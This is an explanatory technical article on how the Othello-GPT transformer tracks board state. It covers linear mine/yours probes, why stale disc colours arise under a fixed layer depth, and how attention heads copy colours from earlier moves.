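# Stale tile colours and flip correction in Othello-playing transformers

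## What does Othello-GPT have to keep track of, and how can we read it?

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves, with no board, rules or disc colours, to find out whether a network that only learns to continue sequences also forms an internal picture of what they describe. The network learned to predict legal moves almost without error, and Li and colleagues could recover the state of the board from its activations, the numbers it computes between input and prediction. Othello-GPT has since become a common test case in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, partly because a short program can replay any game and give the true colour of every tile after every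 move.

### The rules that matter

Othello has two players, Black and White, and a board of 8 × 8 tiles. In the standard notation, letters name the columns from left to right and numbers name the rows from top to bottom. The game starts with four discs in the centre, white on d4 and e5, black on e4 and d5, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty tile so that at least one unbroken line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The line can run horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The discs in every such line flip to the player's colour, so one move can flip discs in several directions.

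The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require players to flip every disc they enclose. Only the disc just placed can enclose others, so if the flips leave more opposing discs between two of the mover's, those discs keep their colour. A player who can flip at least one disc must move, and otherwise passes.

Discs never leave the board, so a filled tile stays filled. But its colour can change many times, and the move that changes it may be several tiles away. Every legal move flips at least one disc, so a full game of 60 moves contains at least 60 flips.

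*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts illegal moves by the rule they break: the tile is already occupied, the tile is empty but the move encloses nothing, or the move would be legal only for the other player. To avoid all three, a model has to track which tiles hold discs, what colour each disc is and whose turn it is. Nearly all the difficulty is in tracking the colours, because the other two are easy to work out. A tile holds a disc if it is one of the four in the centre or appears in the list of moves, and Li and colleagues point out that a linear function of the input can distinguish occupied tiles from empty ones. The turn alternates except when a player passes.

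### One tile over four moves

The opening d3, c3, b3, b2 shows the problem. Black plays d3 and flips the white disc on d4, which lies between black discs on d3 and d5. White plays c3 and flips d4 back to white, because it lies on the diagonal between white discs on c3 and e5. Black plays b3 and flips the white disc on c3, which lies between black discs on b3 and d3. White plays b2 and flips c3 back to white, because it lies on the diagonal between white discs on b2 and d4.

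A tile's placement colour is the colour of the player who put a disc there. For c3 this is white, which is wrong after move 3, when the disc is black, and right again after move 4. Each flip reverses a disc's colour, so a predictor that remembers only who played where is wrong about a tile only when its disc has flipped an odd number of times.

A stale colour is one that was correct at an earlier move but that a later flip has made wrong. It can be the colour a tile was placed with or one it took on afterwards. For example, c3 was black at move 3, but that colour is stale after move 4. A computation that fetched it would get c3 wrong, even though c3's placement colour is correct. The four central tiles can also have stale colours, although the move list doesn't include their placement. Here, d4 goes from white to black and back within two moves.

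Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurately a predictor can name a tile's current colour without working out any flips. Garg trained ordinary classifiers on the move number, the tile's location, which player had placed a disc there and how long ago, and a little information about the latest moves. The best classifier was right on 80% of tiles, compared with 46% for chance-level guessing. Empty tiles raised the 80% figure, and accuracy on tiles that hold a disc was 64%.

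Othello-GPT does far better than that, so the question is how it replaces stale colours with current ones before it predicts a move, and whether its remaining wrong tiles and illegal moves come from cases where this replacement fails.

### The network

Li and colleagues used a standard GPT design with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a 512-dimensional internal vector. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each tile where a player can place a disc (all but the four in the centre). Cao and colleagues count 25.3 million parameters in the version they study, which is tiny compared with language models.

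The training set held 20 million computer-generated games in which both sides made random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn. The best possible prediction gives every legal move equal probability and every illegal move none, and the trained network comes close to this. Nanda found in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that, in the games he looked at, the log probabilities of legal moves cluster tightly around −2 (about 14% each), while those of illegal moves are around −11 (about 0.002% each).

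On games that Li and colleagues held out of training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move of the four, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. Another version, trained on about 112,000 championship games between human players, had an error rate of 5.17%, but Nanda, Garg and Cao and colleagues later studied the random-play network.

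At each position in the move list the network keeps a separate vector of 512 numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, which the network has learned for each token, and every layer then adds to it. In the notation of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, layer $l$ does this at position $t$:

$$x_t^{l,\text{mid}} = x_t^{l} + \sum_{h} \text{Att}_l^h(x_t^l), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x_t^{l,\text{mid}})$$

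The running sum $x_t$ is the residual stream. The first equation adds the outputs of the attention heads, which are the only components that carry information from one position to another. A head assigns weights only to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of their contents, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the stream. It therefore has two separable jobs, weighting the positions and determining what to copy from them. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network of 2,048 neurons that works on one position at a time and adds its output to the stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into one score per move, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

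The stream is a sum, so any linear measurement of it splits exactly into contributions from the embedding, each head and each MLP. If the stream encodes the wrong colour for c3, we can use this split to look for the component that put it there.

### Reading a tile with a probe

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property they care about. The network itself stays frozen. For a linear probe on one tile of the Othello board, the prediction is

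$$p = \text{softmax}(W x_t),$$

where $W$ holds three learned directions in the 512-dimensional space, one per possible state of the tile. All 64 tiles together need 192 directions. The same method serves for other properties, such as whether the latest move flipped a tile.

Li and colleagues first trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20% at any layer of the network, while probes with one hidden layer reached error rates as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

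Later work overturned that conclusion. Nanda found a neuron in layer 5 that responded at odd moves to a white disc on one tile together with a black disc on another, and at even moves to the same pattern with the colours swapped. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move (mine) or to the opponent (yours). When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes on mine, yours and empty, accuracy rose to more than 99% in the later layers, compared with only about 75% for linear probes for black, white and empty on the same network. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) also got 99.5% with the mine/yours coding and found that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer.

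The relative coding suits the task because Othello-GPT alternates between predicting Black's moves and White's, and Black's legal moves on any board are the same as White's on that board with all colours swapped. A network that codes tiles as mine or yours can use one set of weights to find the legal moves for both players, while one that codes them as black or white would need two sets, or an extra step to combine colour with turn.

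The black/white probes failed because a linear probe can only form weighted sums, and a disc's colour depends on a product. Let $m = +1$ for a disc that is mine and $-1$ for one that is yours, and let $p = +1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black, is then $m \cdot p$, which no weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ can give. A direction that points to black at one move points to white at the next, and over a whole game the two cancel. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues did this, combining "this disc is mine" with "I am playing White".

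If that guess is right, the probe, not Othello-GPT, did some of the computation. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same worry about the original nonlinear probes and treats the linear result as having settled it. Nanda describes an extreme case in which a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and replay the game on its own. A linear probe is much too weak to do that.

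Garg's classifiers provide another check, because a probe is interesting only to the extent that it beats predictions made without flips. Garg's linear black/white probe scored 74%, below the 80% achievable from placement information alone, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. For mine/yours labels, the baseline was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, closing about nine tenths of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Since the baseline excludes flips, the improvement must come from information about them.

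### Why an unflipped disc changes its label

The relative coding has an odd consequence. Whenever the turn passes to the other player, mine and yours swap, so a disc that nobody has touched gets a new label after every move. A disc that flips keeps its old one. Before the move it belonged to the mover's opponent, which made it yours. After the move it belongs to the player who has just moved, and the other player, now about to move, has to call it yours as well. In symbols, with $0$ for an empty tile, the label of tile $s$ after move $t$ is

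$$m_t(s) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if move } t \text{ placed or flipped the disc on } s \\ -m_{t-1}(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The opening from before shows both cases. Black's disc on d3 never flips.

| After move | Next to play | Colour of c3 | True label of c3 | Label of c3 from its placement colour | True label of d3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (White c3) | Black | white | yours | yours | mine |
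| 3 (Black b3) | White | black | yours | mine | yours |
| 4 (White b2) | Black | white | yours | yours | mine |

The disc on c3 changes colour twice but keeps the same label, while the disc on d3 stays the same colour and its label changes with every move. So a label copied from the previous position would be right for the discs that have just flipped and wrong for all the others. It also follows that the label depends only on the number of moves since the disc was last placed or flipped. It is "yours" if that number is even (including zero) and "mine" if it is odd.

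Cao and colleagues measured how a single flip changes the probe's reading. They took 1,000 moves that each flip exactly one disc and paired each with another legal move from the same board that leaves that disc alone. After layer 5, the probe's mine-versus-yours score for the disc differed between the two moves by an average of 13.98 logits (the raw scores that go into a softmax), a very wide gap. They note that the label changes on all the unflipped discs come from the labelling convention and are not a finding about the network.

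Passes break the alternation because the same player moves twice in a row, so the labels of untouched discs stay the same. Nanda describes a vocabulary with a 61st token for passing, but the game records that Cao and colleagues use don't mark passes, so the network would have to infer them from the board. Garg found that the network's predictions are legal at 99.94% of positions overall and at 98.67% of positions right after a pass. Researchers who assign labels by counting odd and even moves will mislabel the board after a pass, so Cao and colleagues replay each game to find out whose turn it is.

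### Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

Even a perfect linear probe shows only that the information is present in the residual stream. Later layers may not use it. To test whether they do, one has to change the activations and see how the predictions change.

Li and colleagues did this by picking a tile, adjusting the activations until their nonlinear probe reported a different colour there, and letting the network carry on from the altered state. If the network relies on this information, its predictions should now fit the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg simplified the edit to a single addition,

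$$x' = x + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is the probe's direction for the desired label and $\alpha$ sets the strength. To turn a disc from yours to mine, they add the tile's mine direction at every layer.

Both groups scored the result on 1,000 unfinished games. If the altered board has $N$ legal moves, they take the network's $N$ most probable moves and count the illegal ones among them plus the legal ones that are missing, so one misplaced move counts as two errors. Without any edit, the predictions had an average of 2.72 errors against the altered board. With the linear edit they had 0.10, or about one misplaced move in every twenty games. The more elaborate method of Li and colleagues gave 0.12, and it worked just as well on altered boards that no legal game could reach (0.06 errors, down from 2.59 without an edit). This result is hard to explain if the network merely matches its input to familiar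 games. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) have since repeated the linear edits with new probes in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, and errors stayed near zero even with several tiles changed at once.

Li and colleagues had to repeat their edit at successive layers, because later layers draw on earlier positions that still carry the original board. In one example, a tile altered at one layer read as its true colour again after the next layer. Nanda got several edits to work by changing only one layer, though he had to tune the strength and calls this the weakest part of his investigation.

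We have strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses its mine/yours labels to choose moves. The edits are much weaker evidence of how it computes those labels, because they act on the finished label. A network that copied a stale colour and then corrected it would respond to them the same way as one that had the right colour from the start.

### Names of tiles and layers

The papers name tiles differently. The World Othello Federation gives Black's four possible first moves as C4, D3, E6 and F5, while Li and colleagues give them as C5, D6, E3 and F4. Li and colleagues use letters for rows (they describe C4 as lying below B4), and so do Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg. Mirroring the board makes the two lists of moves match, but swapping rows and columns does not. Nanda counts from zero, so his board has a tile C0. C2 can therefore mean c2 in standard notation, b3 if letters stand for rows, or c3 if the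 count starts at zero.

The papers also number layers differently. Cao and colleagues and Nanda's post number them from 0 to 7. Li and colleagues write $x^1$ to $x^8$ for the stream after each of the eight layers, so their $x^1$ is the stream after layer 0. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg define $x^0$ as the embedding, before any layer has acted, but their results table lists 90.9% accuracy for the mine/yours probe at $x^0$. The embedding of a single move could hardly support that accuracy. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu report 90.8% for the first of the eight layers, so the 90.9% figure most likely describes the stream after layer 0.

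## Why can the model not simply update the previous board?

A programmer who wanted the board after every move would keep one copy of it and change it as the moves came in:

$$\text{board}(t) = \text{update}(\text{board}(t-1), \text{move}(t)).$$

The update is a recursion that takes the previous board, places the new disc and flips the discs it encloses. The hard part is finding the flips, because which discs move $t$ flips depends on the colours on board $t-1$, which depend on the flips at move $t-1$, and so on back to the start.

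The opening d3, c3, b3, b2 already contains such a chain. White's b2 flips c3 because c3 is black and d4 is white. Black had flipped c3 at move 3, and White had flipped d4 back at move 2, which was possible only because Black had flipped it at move 1. Without the flip at move 3, b2 would enclose nothing and so be illegal.

### The earlier board arrives too late

Only attention carries information between positions. The heads in layer $l$ at position $t$ read the streams $x_1^l, \dots, x_t^l$, which contain what layers 0 to $l-1$ have computed at each position and nothing from layer $l$ or above. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) point out in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that this is true even when a model generates one token at a time and the higher-layer results for earlier positions already exist.

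If the board after move $t-1$ is complete once $k$ layers have acted at that position, the heads in the next layer are the first that can fetch it. The board after move $t$ is then complete after $k+1$ layers at the earliest, so each move adds at least one layer. Starting from the known opening position, eight layers could compute the boards only up to move 8, with no layer left for working out the legal moves. A full game would need about 60 layers, a figure that Nanda and colleagues also give. But their probes read more than 99% of tiles correctly over whole games, so Othello-GPT can't be working this way.

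The same limit applies to any transformer that tracks a changing state. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes how each new state has to lie in a deeper layer than the last, until no layers are left.

Fan and colleagues tested this with a walk on a small grid, where the model reads 100 actions (go forward, turn left, turn right) and has to work out the final location. The walk resembles Othello because the effect of "forward" depends on the current direction, which depends on all the earlier turns. An ordinary transformer got 68% right, while a modified one, in which every layer can read the results of all layers at earlier positions, got 100%. On short programs with three variables and conditional statements, the ordinary transformer scored 33.7% and the modified one 99.1%. Doubling the ordinary model from 4 to 8 layers only raised its score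 to 47.4%.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes another design that feeds the final state at each token into the computation for the next. The model tracked the order of five objects through a long series of swaps with 97% accuracy, compared with under 1% for an ordinary eight-layer transformer. When the feedback came only once every four tokens, accuracy on series of 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%.

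These failures are less relevant to Othello-GPT than they look. The 97% result is for series eight times as long as those in training, while Othello-GPT never handles a game longer than its training games. Fan and colleagues trained on 10,000 walks, while Othello-GPT trained on 20 million games. The experiments show that recursion is hard to replace, but a network with enough data and a fixed maximum sequence length might still compensate for its absence.

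### What the layer count rules out

The model would need 60 layers only if it updated the board one move at a time. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied every process with a finite number of states in which the previous state $q_{t-1}$ and the current input $\sigma_t$ determine the new state, $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$. Othello is one such process. A transformer with $T$ layers can run $T$ steps one at a time, but they prove that a number of layers proportional to $\log T$ is always enough.

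This method combines moves before the board they act on is known. The first round of computation works out the combined effect of moves 1 and 2 on any starting board, and does the same for moves 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. The next round combines these pairs into groups of four. Each further round doubles the group size, so six rounds cover 64 moves.

The general construction requires too wide a network, because it needs an answer for every possible starting board and its internal vector therefore grows in proportion to the number of states. Othello has up to $3^{60} \times 2^4$ arrangements of discs, or about $7 \times 10^{29}$ (many of which no game can reach), while Othello-GPT's vector has 512 numbers. Handling eight moves per layer by brute force would not work either, since there are up to $60^8$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{14}$, sequences of eight moves. A method that exploits Othello's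 structure could be far smaller, though, so the theorem doesn't establish how many layers this network needs.

The chains are also shorter than the game. In the opening above, Black's flip of c3 at move 3 doesn't depend on any earlier flip, because c3 and d3 both still had their placement colours. A network could work out that flip at the same time as the flip at move 1. The longest chain runs through moves 1, 2 and 4, so it has three flips rather than four. Moves in distant parts of the board often don't affect each other.

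Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the network computes the board with many local rules. A reader replied in the comments that the internals of a fast parallel method can look like many local rules, and gave addition as an example. We learn to add column by column, carrying as we go, but a circuit can find all the carries at once in a fixed number of steps. For each column, it checks whether some column to the right produces a carry and all the columns between pass it on.

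Whether a move flips a disc in Othello depends on other flips. Addition is easier in this respect, because a column's digits, which are available from the start, are enough to determine whether it produces a carry or passes one on.

If each position already had a correct list of the discs its move flipped, the network would only need to compute whether each disc had flipped an odd or even number of times. Liu and colleagues show that a single layer can do this: attention counts the flips, and the MLP determines whether the count is odd or even. So the network must use nearly all its depth to find the flips.

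It is less clear how much depth this takes in practice. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a network with one layer and one head, which can't follow any chain of moves, still plays legal moves about 95% of the time. Board labels could be read from this network but did not drive its choice of move. In a network with four layers and one head per layer, the labels did drive the choice, much as in the full-sized network. Most of the task therefore needs little or no chaining, and four layers are enough for the network to form a board that it uses.

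### The previous board in a smaller network

A version of Othello-GPT for a 6 × 6 board gives a more direct test of the recursion. It has 8 layers, and a game has at most 32 moves. If it updated the board move by move, one would expect to find the previous board in its activations, along with a record of the discs that the latest move captured. The current board would then follow from these rules, with mine and yours always named from the viewpoint of the player now about to move:

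| Tile on the previous board | Effect of the latest move | Tile now |
|---|---|---|
| yours | none, since players can't capture their own discs | yours |
| mine | captured | yours |
| mine | not captured | mine |
| empty | disc placed here | yours |
| empty | no disc placed here | empty |

Linear probes read the previous board from this network almost as accurately as the current one. That seems to support the recursion, but the support is weak. With $+1$ for mine, $-1$ for yours and $0$ for empty, the table is equivalent to

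$$\text{previous} = \text{current} + 2 \cdot \text{captured} + \text{placed},$$

where "captured" and "placed" are 1 if the latest move did that to the tile and 0 if not. The right-hand side is a weighted sum. So if a network has linear directions for the current board, the captured discs and the latest move, a linear probe can find the previous board too, even if the network never used it as an input.

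The layer count is stronger evidence, and it goes against the recursion. A network that strictly updated the previous board would need 31 layers to reach the last board it has to compute, but the probes' accuracy peaks after about five. The network must be working on many moves in parallel.

In one alternative account, the model computes simple properties of each tile as early as it can and combines them later using conditions such as "only a filled tile can be mine or yours". Emptiness fits this account well, because it depends only on the list of moves. In the 8 × 8 network, Nanda and colleagues found that a probe for empty versus filled tiles was 76.8% accurate before the attention heads of layer 0 and 98.9% accurate after them. But the account doesn't explain how the network finds the flips.

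### Does information from the past have to be wrong?

Another comment on the post by Lin and colleagues argues more generally that the network can't compute the current board from finished earlier boards. If the model finishes every board at the same layer, only heads after that layer can read the finished earlier boards, and by then the current board is finished too. Any information the network uses from earlier moves must therefore be "only partway computed". The comment concludes that no single component can be solely responsible for deciding which discs flip, because it would need its own earlier outputs as inputs. It suggests that in Othello-GPT "partway computed" means probably true, based on heuristics.

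The argument assumes that all boards are finished at about the same layer, which isn't quite right. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, plots probe accuracy for each layer and move. In each layer, accuracy is very high up to some move and then falls. Boards from early in the game are therefore finished in earlier layers, and later positions can read them. But a head that reads the finished board from move 10 at move 40 gets none of the flips in between. The argument still holds for recent moves, which matter most.

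The information may still be correct. A disc in a corner, for example, can never flip because no line continues past it, so once a head has copied its placement colour, that colour is final. A network could in principle pass on only settled tiles and leave the others undecided. In one version of this, discussed in the comment, the network computes one half of the board before the other. The comment's objection is that this would waste capacity whenever play stays in one half. A bigger problem is that lines cross from one half to the other, so neither half can be settled alone.

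A provisional colour can also be wrong without being stale. If an early layer wrongly marks a disc as flipped, the disc may get a colour it has never had.

However, stale colours are normal. Every move flips at least one disc, so even the programmer's recursion starts each step from a board with at least one colour that is about to become wrong. The recursion fixes these colours in the same step, using a board that is otherwise correct, but Othello-GPT has to account for several moves at once, using boards that may contain other errors.

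A stale input does not always lead to a wrong output. Suppose the computation for White's move at b2 used a board on which d4 was still black, as it was after move 1. The line from b2 to the white disc on e5 would then enclose both c3 and d4, and both would correctly end up white.

The depth limit therefore makes some provisional values unavoidable when a chain of flips is long, but it doesn't prove that they must be stale. We should expect stale colours if the heads copy colours from earlier positions, and only measurements can show whether they do.

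### Placement colours and provisional boards

The information a head can copy depends on its layer. In layer 0, each earlier position holds only the embedding of its move and its place in the sequence. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note behind the post by Lin and colleagues, describes how the embedding records the tile just played and some layer 0 heads copy this to other positions. The place in the sequence also shows who moved, as long as nobody has passed. So a layer 0 head can copy the fact that White played c3 at move 2, which gives the placement colour of c3.

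The model can add a guess about the neighbouring tiles, since some moves are especially likely to flip certain discs. But this guess is the same in every game that has the same move at the same point in the sequence, because that position doesn't yet contain any information about the other moves.

From layer 1 on, the earlier positions hold provisional boards, which improve with every layer until near the end. The table converts the probe accuracies reported by Nanda and colleagues into wrong tiles out of 64, taking their first column to be the residual stream after layer 0.

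| Heads in layer | Accuracy of the boards they can read | Wrong tiles per board |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no board yet | – |
| 1 | 90.9% | 5.8 |
| 2 | 94.8% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 98.3% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.6 |
| 6 | 99.4% | 0.4 |
| 7 | 99.6% | 0.3 |

Even the boards available to layer 1 contain more than placement colours, since they are 90.9% accurate, compared with the 81% that Garg reached without flips. These figures are averages over all moves, so boards late in the game are less accurate than the table's figures. The probes don't show how many of the wrong tiles have stale colours.

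In one game from the bachelor's thesis, Black flipped a tile at move 16, but the model's provisional board after the first layer at move 18 still had it as white.

A provisional colour can improve between layers, so a head in layer 3 may copy the right colour from a position where a head in layer 1 copied the wrong one. But if layer 0 has copied a placement colour that a flip has made wrong, that colour stays in the residual stream until another component adds enough in the opposite direction to outweigh it.

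## How do attention heads bring in colours from earlier moves?

At position $i$, attention head $h$ adds this vector to the residual stream:

$$\text{out}_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \; W_O^h W_V^h \; x_j$$

The vector $x_j$ is the residual stream at the source position $j$ at the start of the head's layer. The attention weight $A_{ij}^h$ sets how much position $j$ contributes to the head's output at position $i$. The weights come from a softmax, so they are never negative and add up to 1. The OV matrix $W_O^h W_V^h$ determines what the head reads from $x_j$ and writes at position $i$. In Othello-GPT, $W_V$ compresses the stream's 512 numbers to 64 and $W_O$ expands them back to 512, so one head can carry at most 64 independent quantities from each position.

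The formula limits how a head can treat old colours. The stream at position 7 contains nothing about move 8, so a head reading from it gets no information about discs that move 8 flipped. The head also has only one weight for the whole position, so giving position 7 less weight because one tile has since changed colour also reduces the information about the other 63. The OV matrix is fixed after training, so it acts the same way on every source position in every game.

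The working note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* separates the effects of attention and the OV part in one game, where a player fills the tile the note calls B3 at move index 29. At the next position, head 2 of layer 0 provides most of the signal that B3 is no longer empty, and most of that signal comes from position 29. This head attends mainly to the previous position, whatever tile the player chose there. Its OV part produces a spike only where somebody played B3. The product of the two is large one move after B3.

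### Keeping a label or reversing it

Colours are harder to copy than emptiness because the label of an unflipped disc changes after every move. A head that copies colours has to keep labels from an even number of moves back and reverse labels from an odd number back. It can't easily do both, because its attention weights are never negative and its OV matrix is the same at every position. If it attended evenly to all positions, the labels of an unflipped disc would cancel out.

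Many heads avoid this problem by attending mainly to one player's moves. A Mine head attends mainly to moves by the player about to move, which are 1, 3, 5 and so on moves before the latest one, so it has to reverse the labels to copy colours correctly. A Yours head attends mainly to the opponent's moves, which are the latest move and those 2, 4, 6 and so on before it, so it has to keep the labels as they are.

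As a simplified model, suppose that a head reads the label of tile $s$ as the number $m_j(s)$ from before ($+1$ for mine, $-1$ for yours, $0$ for empty). Its push towards "mine" at position $i$ is then

$$g_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \, m_j(s),$$

where $g_h$ is positive if the head keeps labels and negative if it reverses them. The result is a weighted vote among the colours that the tile had at the positions the head looks at.

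In the opening d3, c3, b3, b2, the disc on c3 goes from white to black and back to white, but its label stays "yours". At position 4, a Mine head reads position 3 and reverses "yours" to "mine", which supports black, the stale colour. A Yours head reads the earlier position 2 and keeps "yours", which supports white, the correct colour.

A Mine head doesn't attend to the latest move's position in the sequence, so for every disc that move flipped, the most recent colour the head can copy is stale. A Yours head does attend to that position, but the new colour is available there only if an earlier layer has already computed the flip.

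Each head is named after the player whose moves it attends to, not the discs it copies. This makes little difference in layer 0 because each source position holds only one move. From layer 1 on, a Mine head can copy discs of either colour from the provisional boards. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu describe the heads as tracking the pieces that each player "first placed", which fits layer 0 but is too narrow for the later layers.

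### Where the two kinds of head occur

Hazineh and his co-authors took a network with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer and sorted the heads by what they attend to. The table gives their results, with layers numbered from 0.

| Layer | Mine heads (%) | Yours heads (%) | First or last moves only (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
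| 3 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 28.8 | 49.5 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 49.2 | 24.2 |

Each head is 12.5% of its layer. Some shares aren't multiples of 12.5% because the counts cover a whole dataset of games, and the same head can be classed differently from game to game. Across all layers, about 70% of heads, or roughly 45 of 64, are Mine or Yours heads. The paper's table puts three heads in layer 0 and two in layer 1 under "other", although its text describes the first four layers as containing only Mine and Yours heads.

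The two working notes behind the "bag of heuristics" post suggest what the three other heads in layer 0 do. The note on blank cells finds that heads 0, 2 and 7 read odd distances, while heads 3 and 6 read even ones (its closing summary lists head 5 in place of 6). In *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, heads 1, 4 and 5 pass on whether anyone has filled a particular tile. Their attention weights stay fairly constant, and the signal comes from the OV part. This makes sense because whether a tile is empty doesn't depend on which player filled it.

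This gives three Mine heads, two Yours heads and three others, as in the table. Nanda and colleagues list heads 1, 3 and 8 as one group and heads 4 and 7 as the other, which are the same heads if they count from 1. But they say the first group attends to "your" moves, presumably from the viewpoint of the player who has just moved. The distances are therefore more reliable than the names for matching heads between papers.

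Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang's earlier report, *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, shows that the division appears even in a single-layer network. In that network, a Yours head gives weight to the current position, but one Mine head gives it almost none. The pattern isn't peculiar to Othello's flips, since Davis and Sukthankar (2024), in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, found a similar one in a chess model, where 20 of 144 heads follow the past moves of either the current player or the opponent.

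Chiu and his co-authors also looked at the OV matrices of the one-layer network and found about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, with no structure they could interpret. Many positive eigenvalues would mean that a head mostly writes back the same directions it reads. But a layer 0 head that supplies colours has to read one thing (which tile a player has just filled) and write another (whose disc is there). We therefore can't infer much from the eigenvalues about whether the heads copy colours.

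### How far back the heads look

In the game that Hazineh and his co-authors plotted, heads in early layers attend to moves throughout the game, while heads in later layers attend only to the most recent moves. The later heads' focus on recent moves should reduce the influence of stale colours. Suppose a disc flipped four moves ago after keeping its old colour for a long time. If a Mine head gives equal weight to the last ten positions of its player, two of them carry the new colour and eight carry the old one. If the head attends only to the last two, both carry the new colour.

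*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* also finds that heads typically give less weight to more distant moves, and that their attention patterns hardly change from game to game. Over 200 games, the average variance of an attention weight was 0.0007. Some heads could still adjust their weights noticeably to the game, which they would have to do to give less weight to a position because its colours had become stale. That variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.026, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over 25 moves gives each of them a weight of only 0.04.

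Hazineh and his co-authors suggest that the board is largely complete by layer 4, which would explain why layers 6 and 7 contain few Mine heads and many heads that attend only to the first or last moves. A head that attends to the last move or the one before it could copy information about a finished board from that position. They suspect that heads fixed on the first move may be inactive, since a head's attention has to go somewhere.

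### How a head tells the players apart

A head computes its attention weights from scores. Leaving out a constant, the score is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j),$$

so it depends on both the position doing the looking and the position it looks at. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, broke such scores down to find out what produces the alternating pattern. They trained a smaller Othello-GPT with 6 layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 1.2 million parameters. Its accuracy was 99.5%, compared with 99.9% for the original.

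Their method relies on dictionary features. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network trained to rebuild activations from as few parts as possible, approximates each activation vector as

$$x \approx \sum_k w_k d_k,$$

where each $d_k$ is a fixed direction and most of the strengths $w_k$ are zero. Ideally, each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as "the latest move was on this tile". He and colleagues trained a separate dictionary on the output of every attention block and every MLP. They write L1M379 for feature 379 of the MLP in layer 1, and L2A474 for feature 474 of the attention block in layer 2.

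Both vectors in the attention score are sums of features, so the score splits into contributions from pairs of features, one from each position. He and colleagues split the score this way for head 0 of layer 1, which attends to the other player's moves. They examined the score for token 14, a black move, attending to token 13, a white one. For token 13, the most important contributions came from its position embedding (the learned vector for its place in the sequence) and two features, L0M847 and L0A659, all of which indicate a white move. For token 14, they came from its position embedding and L0A195, which both indicate a black move.

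The alternating pattern therefore comes from position in the sequence together with early features for the move's colour. He et al. omit the particular input because they consider this behaviour relatively universal for the head. The breakdown explains only one score at a time, but the softmax compares all the scores at a position. They say their method doesn't explain the scores' relative strengths, so it doesn't explain why distant moves get less weight.

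The 6 × 6 network from the previous section shows how later layers could still use this information. According to *othello gpt 1* (2025), the original position embedding has no discernible meaning by the input to layer 2. But a probe for whether a position is odd or even, and whether it is the first or last, is 100% accurate from the middle of layer 0 to layer 6. Odd and even positions distinguish the players, so that information survives even though the exact position is lost.

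After a pass, a head that relied only on this cue would wrongly reverse the label of every disc it copied from before the pass. Nearly all the network's predictions right after a pass are still legal, so the network may have another way to determine whose move it was, or it may often predict legal moves without the right labels.

### One feature and its three sources

He and colleagues also traced the colours themselves. They gave their network a randomly chosen game and took the most strongly active feature in the attention output of layer 2 at move 8, which was L2A474. This feature represents the state of six tiles around the centre of the board. To find its sources, they used the OV formula with the source stream split into features. Feature $k$ at position $j$ contributes

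$$A_{ij}^h \; w_k \; \left( e_Y \cdot W_O^h W_V^h d_k \right)$$

to feature $Y$ at position $i$ through head $h$, where $e_Y$ is the direction that the autoencoder uses to measure $Y$.

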